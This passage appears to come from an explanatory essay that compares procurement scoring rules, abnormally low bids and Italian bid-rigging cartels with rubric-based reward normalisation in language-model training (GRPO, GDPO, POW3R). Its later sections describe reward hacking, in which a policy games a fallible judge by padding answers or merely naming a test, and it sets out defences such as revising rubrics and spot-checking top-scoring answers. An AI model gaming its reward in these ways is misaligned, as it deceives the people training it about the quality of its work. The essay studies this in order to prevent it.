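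Evidence from Italy suggests that this uncertainty makes firms bid less aggressively on price. In *Suppliers' Behavior in Competitive Tendering*, Albano, Dini and Zampino (2008) studied 20 contracts for IT services that the purchasing agency Consip awarded for the finance ministry. Winners offered average discounts of about 46% from the maximum price under absolute formulas and 27% under relative ones. Adjusted for promised quality, experience, contract value and the number of bids, the difference in discounts across all 132 bids was still 16 to 21 percentage points. Albano and his colleagues also report a 26% to 33% improvement in price relative to promised quality.

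They suggest that under a relative formula, firms try to bid close to the lowest or average price they expect, which makes them cautious. Some of the regressions show lower quality marks under absolute formulas, so these formulas may also have shifted some effort from quality to price.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The formula varied only between contracts, so the comparison is based on 20 cases rather than 132. Consip may have chosen some formulas in response to earlier tenders, and the data don't include the quality that firms delivered.

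Relative formulas may also make experience from one tender less useful in the next. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, ask when a firm that knows how to bid in one tender can apply the same reasoning to another. The question matters in Chile, for instance, where hospitals set their own weights and a medicine supplier may bid in hundreds of tenders. In the paper's model, each firm's quality score is fixed and public, and only its cost is private.

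Under a linear rule, changing the weight on price leaves the bidding problem essentially the same. With price weight $\lambda$, a firm's quality $q$ is worth as much as a price cut of $q(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. If $q$ is 40 and the price weight falls from 50% to 40%, the equivalent price cut grows from 40 to 60. A firm with a cost of 100 can then make the corresponding adjustments to its rivals' costs, work out what it would have bid under the old weight with a cost of 80, and add 20.

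Feffer and Tokarski prove that no such translation exists for the lowest-price ratio unless all firms have the same quality score. Suppose two firms have quality scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the best possible price score is 1. At a price weight of 30%, the weaker firm can score at most 0.44, while its rival scores at least 0.56 whatever it charges. At 50%, the weaker firm can win if its rival charges more than two and a half times as much. The theorem implies that what a firm learned under one weight may not carry over to another, but not that buyers pay more under the ratio.

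### What an absolute formula costs

A buyer can prevent these reversals by using an absolute formula. If a price of $p$ earns $50(1 - p/200)$ points, A leads B by 10 points on price whether or not C bids, so B wins in both cases. Firms can also calculate their price points before they bid. Other bids may still affect eligibility if the buyer excludes offers far from the average.

The main drawback of absolute formulas is that the buyer has to know something about market prices. Ten of the 14 in the Dutch study require an input such as a reference price or a price range. If every bid for the school-cleaning contract came in above €140,000, all of them would get zero price points and price would have no influence. Price would also have no influence if every bid were below €100,000, since each would get the full 40 points.

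Denfield advises buyers not to guess a maximum price for innovative goods or services they know little about. He also expects a published maximum to raise bids. The Italian contracts can't show whether it does, because they had maximum prices under both kinds of formula. An absolute formula also reveals in advance how much more the buyer will pay for an extra point of quality, which can be politically awkward for a sensitive public service.

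Denfield's compromise is to set the maximum at twice the median bid. This makes the formula relative again, although an extreme bid usually moves the median less than it moves the minimum. Suppose B had 39 quality points instead of 42. Without C, the maximum would be 240 and B would beat A by 59.8 to 59.2. With C, the maximum would be 200 and A would beat B by 55 to 54.

### Rescaling totals and rescaling criteria

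GRPO also scores each answer relative to others, but it can't reverse a ranking in this way. It subtracts the same average from each answer's total reward and divides by the same standard deviation, so the answer with the higher reward always has the higher advantage.

The other answers affect whether an advantage is positive. Answer 1 to the bicarbonate question had a reward of 0.73 and an advantage of +0.57. If the other three answers had all earned 0.91, its advantage would have been −1.73, and training would have made it less likely instead of more likely. But whatever the other answers earned, its advantage would still be higher than that of any answer with a lower reward.

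The lowest-price ratio can reverse a ranking because it rescales the price points before the buyer adds the quality points. The same can happen when a trainer normalises each criterion separately within a group of answers and then adds the results. Suppose four answers are scored on two equally weighted criteria. Answer 1 meets only the first, Answers 2 and 3 meet only the second, and Answer 4 meets neither. In a second group, Answer 3 meets the first criterion instead of the second, and nothing else changes.

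| Method | Group 1: Answer 1 | Group 1: Answer 2 | Group 2: Answer 1 | Group 2: Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Each criterion normalised separately | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Criteria weighted by their variance | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

With separate normalisation, Answer 1 ranks above Answer 2 in the first group and below it in the second, although neither answer has changed. The last row uses DIVA (Cook and colleagues, 2026), which Yazdani and colleagues used as a baseline. DIVA gives more weight to criteria on which the group's answers differ more. The order reverses there too, but with Answer 2 ahead in the first group and Answer 1 ahead in the second. These reversals were calculated, not observed in training.

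If a share $p_j$ of the group meets criterion $j$, separate normalisation makes the difference between meeting and failing it

$$\frac{w_j}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}} .$$

In a group of four, this can overturn only small differences in weight. Larger groups can overturn larger differences because the share of answers that meet a criterion can be closer to zero or one. If one answer out of 16 meets a 3-point criterion, meeting it is worth 12.4, while meeting a 5-point criterion that half the answers meet is worth only 10. The judge may also have credited that one answer by mistake, and the mistake would get the same extra weight.

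### Evidence from GDPO and POW3R

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced normalising each reward separately because ordinary GRPO discards information. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer earns neither. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for both as for one. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole training batch, which doesn't change the order within a group.

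In tool-calling experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On the AIME mathematics competition, GDPO led by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points across three models. GRPO was slightly ahead on a few other tests. The experiments used two or three rewards, such as correctness and length, rather than a long rubric with a fallible judge. They compare the trained models, so they don't show whether reversals occur within groups.

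Separate normalisation didn't make the weights reliable either. Lowering the weight on the length limit to three-quarters or half of the weight on correctness had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics as a defence against gaming. It sorts the criteria into dimensions and normalises each dimension within the group, so that a dimension with many heavily weighted criteria can't dominate the reward. The calculation for two criteria also applies to two dimensions, so under this defence, how two answers rank depends on the other answers in the group.

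*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, a method developed at Scale AI that avoids this. POW3R raises the weight of criteria on which earlier answers to the same prompt differed, then keeps the weights fixed for a full pass through the training data. The other answers in the current group therefore can't change which of two answers scores higher, but the order may change between passes, when the weights are updated.

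POW3R was meant to direct training toward criteria the model could still learn from. In its tests of untrained models, 45% to 51% of the weight was on criteria that either every answer or no answer met. POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level as its competitors in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The main measures were the rubric score and the share of answers that met every required criterion. A different judge marked the final answers, but as with RRT, rubric-based scores can't show whether the policy was gaming the rubric.

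GDPO and POW3R shift weight in opposite directions. A criterion that one answer in 16 meets counts about twice as much as one that half the answers meet under GDPO, but would count about half as much under POW3R, before the limits POW3R places on such changes. Like GDPO, *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents, gives more weight to criteria that fewer answers meet. It reports a smoothed evaluation score of about 0.75 near step 110, compared with 0.70 without the adjustment. The tasks differ too much to show which direction is better.

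A trainer can also limit how far the group changes the weights. *RuACT* (2026) includes a comparison method in which the current group can raise a criterion's weight by at most 50%. One criterion therefore always counts for more than another if its original weight is more than 1.5 times as large.

Rescaling criteria can make rankings less accurate. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* adjusted a judge's continuous scores so that the average gap between meeting and failing a criterion was the same for every criterion. Although the adjustment used the correct labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One cause was that dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors. Dividing by a small standard deviation could have the same effect.

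The paper's own method limits extreme scores, and those limits also depend on the group. The method raised the two shares to 77.2% and 16.1%. Models trained with it scored 52.2 on a writing test, compared with 45.8 for models trained on the unadjusted scores. So letting the other answers influence the reward can improve it, at least when the aim is to rank answers by how many criteria they meet.

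### Why a policy has no use for sham answers

Firm C might submit a hopeless bid because B has promised it a subcontract or has the same owner. GRPO creates no comparable incentive to sacrifice one answer to help another. The same policy writes every answer in a group, normally without seeing the others, and the algorithm adjusts the probability of each answer according to that answer's own advantage. If a terrible answer happened to move another answer up the ranking, its own low advantage would still make similar answers less likely.

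Reversals can still happen by accident when a method rescales each criterion within the group. Because the policy writes new answers for every group, some of these reversals should cancel out over a training run. The extra weight that GDPO gives to rarely met criteria does not cancel out, because it applies whenever few answers in a group meet a criterion.

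## Why some bids are abnormally low, and how buyers screen them

Suppose five firms bid to resurface a road. Four ask for €1 million and the fifth asks for €700,000. The fifth bid is abnormally low if the buyer doubts that the firm can do the work as offered at that price. It may be a bargain, because the firm might own a quarry nearby or have idle machines. But a low price can have worse causes, and the scoring rule gives it the same points whatever the cause.

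### Mistakes, gambles and investments

A bid may be abnormally low because the firm underestimated the cost. Suppose the job would cost any firm €1 million, and each firm's estimate is equally likely to be anything from €900,000 to €1.1 million. The estimates are right on average, but the firm with the lowest estimate wins. The winner's estimate averages €967,000 with two bidders, €933,000 with five and €918,000 with ten. If every firm adds €50,000 for profit, the winner makes about €17,000 on average with two bidders but loses about €17,000 with five. Economists call this the winner's curse. Firms can avoid it by adding a larger margin when they have more rivals, though inexperienced firms may not know to do this.

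A firm may also bid low because it won't have to bear the loss. Suppose the road costs €800,000 if the ground is firm and €1.2 million if it is soft, with equal probability. A firm that has to finish the job needs €1 million to break even. A firm with no assets can go bankrupt if the ground is soft, so it breaks even at €800,000. The buyer might pay the extra €400,000 rather than look for another contractor, and a firm that expects this can bid low and plan to renegotiate. According to *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013), such firms also push reliable rivals to cut their prices.

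Some firms accept a loss as an investment, for example to enter a new market. Others set a very low price on one scored item because the points are worth more to them than the loss, as in a skewed bid.

### What happened when Turin let the lowest bid win

Decarolis (2014) used a reform in Turin to measure how contracts turn out when the lowest price wins. Italian authorities had to award public works below about €5 million under a formula that automatically excluded the largest discounts. In early 2003, after a bid-rigging case, the City of Turin and then the surrounding county began awarding contracts to the bidder with the largest discount they judged reliable. The central government stopped other authorities from doing the same.

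Decarolis compared the changes in Turin with those in similar northern Italian authorities that kept the formula. The contracts were mostly for simple roadworks, and price was the only criterion. The first two rows of the table are in percentage points of the buyer's maximum price.

| Effect of the switch | City | County |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | +12 to 14 | about +8 |
| Cost overrun | +4 to 7 | about a third of the city's, not significant |
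| Delay, as a share of the agreed time | +19% to 39% | about a third of the city's, not significant |
| Days between opening bids and awarding the contract | +24 to 34 | +35 to 59 |

By these estimates, overruns cost the city between a third and half of what it had saved on price. The abstract of the published version gives a higher figure, "at least half". Even with overruns, the final cost fell by about 8% of the maximum price, or €80,000 to €100,000 per contract.

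Decarolis uses the time between opening bids and awarding the contract as a rough measure of how thoroughly an authority checks bids. This time rose more in the county than in the city. The county got smaller discounts, but its overruns and delays didn't clearly increase. Decarolis concludes that checking bids prevents poor performance but costs the buyer about a third of the initial savings, because firms that expect a check bid less aggressively. This conclusion relies on comparing two authorities that also differ in other ways. For instance, the county depends more on state transfers, so it has less money for contractors that ask for more. The effects on overruns and delays were also no longer statistically significant when Decarolis controlled for changes within each authority over time, though the effect on discounts remained.

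Decarolis cites two American studies with similar results. Cameron (2000) examined 93 long-term power contracts and found that auctions made breach of contract 50% more likely than negotiation did. Ashenfelter and colleagues (1997) found more overruns and delays in New York construction after a policy replaced general contractors with competition among many smaller firms. None of these studies tracks bids that a buyer had flagged as abnormally low, so they are evidence about price competition in general.

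Checking bids is cheap compared with the savings in Turin. Even if two engineers spent 58 days on it, their wages would come to about €19,000. But small authorities award few contracts and may not employ engineers. In 2008, Italy made such authorities use lowest-price auctions for contracts above €1 million. They complained that they couldn't check bids properly, and the government reversed the reform in 2011.

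### Low bids in Sweden

The Swedish Competition Authority commissioned Lundvall and Pedersen's (2011) study, *Osund strategisk anbudsgivning i offentlig upphandling*, after several extremely low bids attracted attention, including some for consultancy work. They call strategic bidding unsound if it breaks the terms of the tender or at least goes against the buyer's intentions. They consider it sound if a firm merely adapts to a poor scoring rule, such as by using better information about quantities to skew its prices, although both kinds can be gaming.

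The most common unsound practice was to offer an item at a low price and then not supply it, so the low price cost the firm nothing. For example, a firm might offer a cheap consultant to earn points, then say that only a more expensive one is available.

A second practice involves framework agreements, under which a buyer ranks several suppliers and orders from them over time. Two companies in the same group bid so that they rank next to each other. They fill orders for normally priced items themselves and pass orders for their cheap items to each other. Lundvall and Pedersen also include sham bids that exploit relative formulas.

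Two-thirds of the public buyers surveyed by Lundvall and Pedersen knew of suppliers that had failed to deliver as promised, mainly in office supplies, food, and technical and IT consultancy. Lundvall and Pedersen couldn't estimate the cost, partly because concrete cases were hard to identify, and some buyers had even saved money from very low winning bids. Most buyers wanted better monitoring of contracts and didn't think a change in the law would help. Lundvall and Pedersen still proposed making bidders prove that an abnormally low bid was serious.

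Konkurrensverket's *Förslag för att underlätta hanteringen av onormalt låga anbud* (2025) proposes requiring buyers, from July 2026, to ask for an explanation whenever a price is more than 30% below the average of all the bids. The €700,000 bid for the road wouldn't trigger this rule, since the average including that bid is €940,000 and the threshold is therefore €658,000. If there were only two bids and one was €1 million, the other would have to be below about €538,000 to trigger it. Buyers could still question a bid above the threshold for other reasons.

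The proposal requires a firm that bids very low to explain how it can perform the contract at that price, and would normally prevent the firm from offering a new explanation in court. It doesn't set a minimum price, because EU law generally forbids buyers to reject low bids automatically. It also doesn't restrict strategic bids as such, since the firm may well intend to deliver.

It is unclear whether buyers could then reject more bids. The law firm Lindahl points out in *New rules to facilitate the handling of abnormally low tenders* that Swedish courts often accept fairly general, standardised explanations. Buyers might still have to accept them under the new wording.

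### The European procedure and a bid of zero euros

Article 69 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive, which the UK's legislation website reproduces in *Rules on Public Contracts*, requires buyers to question a suspicious price before rejecting it. Together with the rulings that Konkurrensverket summarises, it creates the following procedure:

1. The buyer decides whether a price looks abnormally low for the work. The directive sets no threshold. A buyer or a country may set one if it is objective, but comparison with the other bids can't be the only test.
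2. The buyer asks the firm to explain the price and says which parts of the bid look doubtful. An explanation that came with the bid isn't enough, because the firm didn't yet know what the buyer would question.
3. The firm responds. It can point to an efficient method, unusually favourable conditions or an original design, for example, and the buyer must consider any other explanation it offers.
4. The buyer assesses the evidence. It may reject the bid only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for the price. It must reject the bid if the price is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law. If the cause is state aid, it may reject the bid on that ground only if the firm can't show that the aid is lawful.

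Swedish law is stricter at the last step and already requires buyers in most larger tenders to reject a bid if the bidder's explanation is unsatisfactory. English courts have taken a narrower view of the first step, the duty to investigate. In the cases that Local Government Lawyer's *How should contracting authorities deal with abnormally low tenders?* describes, buyers had this duty only if they were excluding a bid for being abnormally low.

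In *Tax-Fin-Lex, C-367/19* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the procedure to a bid of €0. Slovenia's interior ministry had invited bids in 2018 for two years of access to a legal information system, a contract it estimated to be worth €39,959.01. Tax-Fin-Lex, one of two bidders, offered the service for free because it hoped to enter a new market and gain a reference for later tenders. The ministry rejected the bid because of its price and gave the contract to the other firm.

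The court agreed with part of the ministry's reasoning. A public contract under the directive must oblige both sides to provide something, and the chance of future business is too uncertain to count as payment. But as Lewis (2020) explains in *Meaning of ‘contracts for pecuniary interest’*, this definition only determines when the directive applies and doesn't give the buyer a reason to reject a bid. The ministry should have asked Tax-Fin-Lex to explain its price and then judged whether the firm would perform the contract properly. The court left open whether the hope of future business was a good enough explanation.

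The lowest-price ratio can't sensibly score a bid of zero. Every other firm gets no price points, and the zero bid's own score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

### What an inquiry can find, and what a guarantee adds

Suppose two firms each offer to resurface the road for €700,000. One has a quotation for cheap asphalt from its own quarry. The other would have to spend €750,000 on legal wages and market-price asphalt alone. Any formula that uses only the total price scores these bids equally, but the buyer can tell them apart by asking each firm to explain its price and checking the explanation against invoices, wage rates and drawings. The same check may reveal that an honest firm has underestimated the amount of asphalt.

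An inquiry is less useful against a bidder that plans to renegotiate, since the bidder can give a plausible explanation and hide its plan. A financial guarantee can help even if the buyer doesn't discover the plan. In the example with firm and soft ground, a bidder that can walk away at no cost breaks even at €800,000. If it would forfeit a €50,000 guarantee, it needs €850,000 to break even. With a €200,000 guarantee it needs the full €1 million, so it loses its advantage over a reliable bidder.

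The guarantee has to be larger if costs are less predictable. In the Italian contracts, it was usually 20% of the maximum price, while US law requires bonds for the full value of federal construction contracts. Guarantees also have to be collectable. Decarolis recommends central offices for checking bids in Italy, rather than larger guarantees, partly because creditors there wait so long for their money. A guarantee also does little about the winner's curse, because a firm that has unknowingly underestimated its costs doesn't expect to forfeit it.

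### The answer with the highest score

The rubric counterpart of a very low price is a very high score. Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and the judge's errors are equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to +0.1. On average, the highest score will be about 0.09 too high, and GRPO gives the answer with that score the largest advantage.

Random errors by the judge do less damage in training than in a tender, because they favour different answers each time. The policy learns from errors that recur, such as when the judge regularly gives credit for merely naming a test.

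Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, worked out which scoring errors do the most harm. Their analysis ranks the starting model's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), once by true quality and once by the reward. Let $g(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the reward places at rank $u$. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the trained policy beats a random answer from the starting model with probability

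$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the answers that the reward ranks highest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%. The table gives win rates calculated from the formula. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model, and the distance it moves doesn't depend on where the errors are.

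| How the reward ranks answers | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correctly | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| All but the top tenth in reverse order | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

In the third row, stronger optimisation makes the policy worse, which is reward hacking. In the last row, the reward misjudges 90% of answers, yet strong optimisation produces nearly the best possible policy. Errors lower down do matter when the penalty is strong, since that row's win rate at $\beta = 0.2$ is no better than chance.

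The theorem assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores, which is false if padding earns points. But the formula still holds if $g(u)$ is the average quality of the answers at rank $u$. A poor answer that the judge ranks at the top therefore does the same kind of harm as misjudging which of two excellent answers is better.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make rubrics more accurate for the strongest answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, compared two strong answers, and revised the rubric to reflect what distinguished them. In the iterative version, it repeated this with the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. For one medical prompt, two answers had tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

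They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the weighted sum with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. In the table, accuracy is how often the rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's judgment of which of two answers was better. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
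|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Revised with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Revised with one excellent pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Revised with four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Revised with four excellent, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better pairs mainly improved accuracy on the stronger answers, and win rates rose too. Higher accuracy didn't always mean a higher win rate, since diverse pairs gave the best win rates but slightly lower accuracy on the stronger answers than the other four-pair version. In longer training runs, performance under the original rubrics peaked early and fell quickly. It held up much longer under the rubrics revised with diverse pairs, but eventually fell too.

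GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, a deliberate choice that kept differences in taste out of the results. The win rates therefore don't reflect faults that GPT-4.1 overlooks. The health model's HealthBench score also rose from 0.30 to 0.35, but in the earlier medical experiments a score of this kind rose while answers became less appropriate.

### Checking the policy's highest scores

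Zhang and colleagues improved their rubrics before training, using answers from other models. A trainer could also have a stronger judge check the policy's own highest-scoring answers during training, much as a buyer questions the lowest bids. This suggestion rests on reasoning alone, since their experiments don't test it.

Asking the policy to explain a high score would probably achieve little, because it can only produce more text, while a contractor can support its explanation with a supplier's invoice. If the policy could keep its reward by explaining well, training would favour persuasive explanations, whether or not they were true. The trainer also needs an explanation less than a buyer does, because the answer is already finished and the stronger judge can check directly whether the triage decision is right.

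A policy also has no money to put up as a bond. The closest substitute is a fine, deducted from the reward of any answer that fails the check. Suppose a trick adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, and the stronger judge detects it in 80% of the answers it checks and cancels the gain. If the trainer checks one answer out of 16 at random, the chance of detection is only 5%, so the fine must exceed 3.8, almost four times the whole range of the reward, before the trick lowers the expected reward. If only one answer uses the trick and it scores highest, checking just the top answer raises the chance of detection to 80%, and a fine just over 0.05 is enough.

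The stronger judge can also make mistakes, and the policy may learn to exploit them. Once the judge's verdicts affect the reward, it can no longer serve as the reference, so the trainer needs another judge to measure whether quality has improved.

Checking the top answer works best while the trick is rare. If eight of the 16 answers use it and tie for first, checking one of them requires a fine of more than 1.8. If all 16 use it, the top answer is no more suspicious than any other, and a trigger based on the group's average, like Sweden's 30% rule, would also miss the trick because no answer would stand out.

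## Cut-offs, bands and pass marks

A cut-off is a value at which a tiny change in a bid has a large effect on its score or eligibility. For example, if the town requires at least 15 of the 30 staffing points, a bid with 14 is eliminated and a bid with 15 may win. A firm just below a cut-off therefore gains a lot from a small improvement, but once it has passed the cut-off it may gain nothing from the next one.

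### Why offers gather at an edge

Suppose again that each unit of quality is worth 10 to the buyer, and that $q$ units cost a firm $aq^2$, where a lower $a$ means a more efficient firm. If every unit earns 10 points, the firm offers $5/a$ units. Now suppose the panel marks quality in bands, with 40 points for at least 4 units, 80 for at least 8, and so on. No firm will offer 5 units, because the fifth adds to its costs but earns no points. A firm will offer exactly 4 if its payoff from doing so, $40-16a$, is greater than both the 0 it gets from offering none and the $80-64a$ it gets from offering 8. This holds for any $a$ between 0.83 and 2.5. Without the bands, these firms would have offered between 2 and 6 units.

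In this example, the bands lead each firm to move its offer to the nearest band edge. The buyer gets less from a firm that would have offered 5 units and more from one that would have offered 3, but it can no longer tell the two apart on quality.

Some buyers score prices in bands too. González Chapela (2019), in *Weight Values, Scoring Rules and Abnormally Low Tenders Criteria in Multidimensional Procurement*, lists the price formulas in a sample of Spanish military tenders. One gave full points to the lowest bid, 11/12 of the points to bids up to 5% above it, and 10/12 to bids between 5% and 10% above it. If the lowest price is €100,000, a firm can raise its bid from €101,000 to €105,000 without losing points, but it loses a twelfth of the price points if it bids one euro more. Another formula, used once, gave full points for a discount of between 5% and 7% from the buyer's maximum price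 and fewer points for larger discounts. A firm that offered 20% off got 10% of the points, while a firm that offered no discount got 60%.

A cap is a limit beyond which a better offer earns no extra points. In the school-cleaning tender, bids below €100,000 earn no extra price points, so a firm that could do the work for €85,000 has no reason to bid less than €100,000. Three of the Spanish construction auctions in *Scoring Rules and Competitive Behavior in Best Value Construction Auctions* (Ballesteros-Pérez, Skitmore and colleagues, 2016) had caps, at discounts of 8%, 10% and 20%. Bids in those three were about as spread out as in the rest of the sample, but three auctions are too few to show whether firms bunch at a cap.

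The evidence of bunching is better for exclusion limits. Earlier work by Ballesteros-Pérez and other colleagues, cited by González Chapela, found that when firms can calculate the limit for abnormally low bids in advance, most of them bid just short of it. When the limit depends on the bids themselves, firms have to guess where it will be or try to move it.

### A limit that the bids set

The Italian formula that Turin abandoned in 2003 calculates its limit from the bids. Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, describe how it works:

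1. Rank the discounts and set aside the highest 10% and the lowest 10%.
2. Average the rest.
3. Average those of the remaining discounts that are above the first average. The result is the limit.
4. Award the contract to the highest discount below the limit.

If 50 firms offer discounts of 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%, the first average is 25.5% and the limit is 35.5%. The firm offering 35% wins, and the 15 firms that offered more are excluded.

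If every firm controls one bid, the theory predicts that they all offer a discount of zero. A firm that offered more would exceed the limit and lose, while offering zero gives it a one-in-50 chance of winning at the maximum price. No other common discount is stable. If everyone offered 10%, for example, a firm could drop to 0% and win, because the lowest discounts are left out of the averages but remain eligible to win.

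The prediction fails when one firm controls enough bids. Suppose the maximum price is €300,000 and one firm controls seven of the 50 bids. If every bid offers a zero discount, the firm's expected revenue is €42,000. But the firm can offer a tiny discount with one bid and slightly larger discounts with the other six. The rule sets aside five of those six, but the sixth stays in and raises the limit above the tiny discount, so the tiny discount wins and the firm's revenue is almost €300,000. In general, a group needs two bids plus 10% of the total to do this.

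A group can also win when the other firms offer real discounts. Suppose the other 43 bids lie between 17% and 18%, and the group bids 18.1% once and 56% six times. One of the 56% bids remains after trimming and raises the first average to about 18.5%, above every bid except those at 56%. The limit is then 56%, and the highest bid below it is the group's own 18.1%.

In Turin, a court found that eight cartels with 95 member firms had rigged 276 roadwork auctions this way between 2000 and 2003. The cartels won 184 of them. The evidence included confessions and intercepted phone calls in which the firms spoke of "supporting bids", which were too extreme to win but helped a partner. In one auction with 56 bidders, nearly everybody offered about 18%, several members of one cartel offered far more, and another member of that cartel won from the edge of the cluster. The cartels also competed with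 each other. Some pushed the average up while others pushed it down, so an outsider bidding 17% or 18% sometimes won.

Conley and Decarolis then looked for similar groups in 802 auctions held in northern Italy between 2005 and 2010. They tested whether firms with shared owners, staff or subcontracts entered the same auctions unusually often, and whether those firms' bids moved the average unusually far. Together, the tests had detected every Turin cartel except one that rarely coordinated its bids. In the wider sample, the results suggest that coordinated groups affected at least 30% of the auctions, although nobody has proved this in court.

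The bids in these auctions were close together. The winning discount was only 0.2 percentage points above the next one on average, compared with 5.1 points in similar auctions where the lowest price won. In the lowest-price auctions, firms farther from the site offered smaller discounts, as one would expect if bids reflect costs, but distance made almost no difference under the average-bid rule.

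The manipulation probably saved the authorities money. Winning discounts averaged 17.4% in the rigged Turin auctions and 13.4% in the wider sample, whereas in theory they would be zero if nobody coordinated. Discounts were larger in the lowest-price auctions, averaging 28.9%, but that is only a correlation because the authorities chose which rule to use. The causal evidence comes from Turin's switch to lowest-price awards, described earlier, which also raised winning discounts. Branzoli and Decarolis studied the same reform and found that it reduced the number of bidders by 35 to 65 per auction. Some of the missing bidders may have existed only to supply extra bids.

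### What a near-lottery costs

Under a rule that ignores costs, a contractor with high costs will often win. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis, 2018) estimated firms' costs from 1,013 Italian roadwork auctions in which the lowest reliable price won, then simulated who would have won under the average-bid rule.

| Simulated average-bid auction | Winner's extra cost | Auctions with a costlier winner |
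|---|---|---|
| 7 bidders with equal chances | 43% | 86% |
| 73 bidders with equal chances | 45% | 89% |
| 73 bidders, some in groups, with equal chances | 18% | 75% |
| The same, but groups manipulate the average | 13% | 54% |
| Mix of the last two rows | 16% | 66% |

The last row is his main estimate. In it, he assumes that groups manipulate the average in 43% of auctions, a share taken from the tests by Conley and Decarolis. Groups reduce the waste in these simulations because he assumes that each group gives the work to its cheapest member. Decarolis considers 16% a lower bound, partly because less efficient firms probably enter average-bid auctions. Other versions of the model gave figures of up to 35%. All these figures are simulated using a model of firms' costs, not measured from an actual reform.

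The rule does achieve its purpose. A high price and a nearly random winner make the contractor less likely to default, and a small authority doesn't need engineers to check the bids. Decarolis lists Chile, China, Japan and Switzerland among the countries that automatically exclude abnormal bids.

Supporting bids, like sham bids, have no direct counterpart in GRPO, because an answer that helps another one still gets its own low advantage. Automatic exclusion, however, could harm training even without manipulation. If a trainer discarded every answer that scored far above its group's average, on the suspicion that it had gamed the judge, the model would get no reward for answers that really were much better.

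### Two Spanish studies

Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues examined 124 Spanish auctions from 2003 to 2008, mostly in construction. The auctions used 47 combinations of price formula and exclusion rule. Exclusion rules, where used, disqualified any bid below $(1-t)$ times the average, with $t$ between 0.04 and 0.25. The researchers sorted the combinations into three levels on each of three features and ran a regression. The table converts their estimates into the average bid as a percentage of the estimated cost. It changes one feature at a time and keeps the other two at the middle level.

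| Feature | Highest bids | Middle level | Lowest bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on price | up to a third: 110% | 91% | over two-thirds: 77% |
| Exclusion limit | under 5% below the average: 107% | 91% | at least 15% below, or none: 79% |
| Where the formula is steepest | far from the lowest bid: 102% | equally steep throughout: 91% | near the lowest bid: 82% |

Firms bid higher when a low bid was more likely to disqualify them, as the argument about edges predicts, and their bids were closer together. The three features explained 89% of the variation in this measure and predicted most outcomes of seven later auctions to within 10%. The main exception was that firms bid up to 20% lower than predicted, which the study attributes to the recession that had begun by then.

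These correlations may not be causal, because buyers chose the rules, and a buyer who expects fierce competition or fears bad workmanship may choose a different limit. The regression has only 47 data points and doesn't control for the type of work. One bidder supplied the cost estimates for all 124 auctions, so an error in that firm's view of the market would affect every figure in the table.

González Chapela better separated the effect of a rule from the habits of the buyer who chose it by comparing tenders from the same agency. He used 477 contracts for services such as catering and vehicle repair that the Spanish armed forces awarded between 2012 and 2016. Raising the weight on price by 10 percentage points lowered the price paid by 2% to 2.5%. He notes that a Dutch study of services for unemployed people found a fall of 8% to 16%. Formulas that are steepest near the lowest bid, such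 as the lowest-price ratio, lowered the price by about 9%, but only in the 356 tenders for which he knew the number of bidders. In the full sample, the estimate was about 4% and could have been due to chance.

The type of exclusion rule made no detectable difference, whether the limit depended on the buyer's cost estimate, the average bid, or the average and the number of bidders. The construction study compared strict limits with lenient ones, so the two results are compatible. The military agencies also asked firms to explain very low bids instead of excluding them automatically, which made crossing the limit less risky. Prices were about 5% lower under absolute formulas than under relative ones, but this difference, unlike the large one in the Italian IT contracts, was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero.

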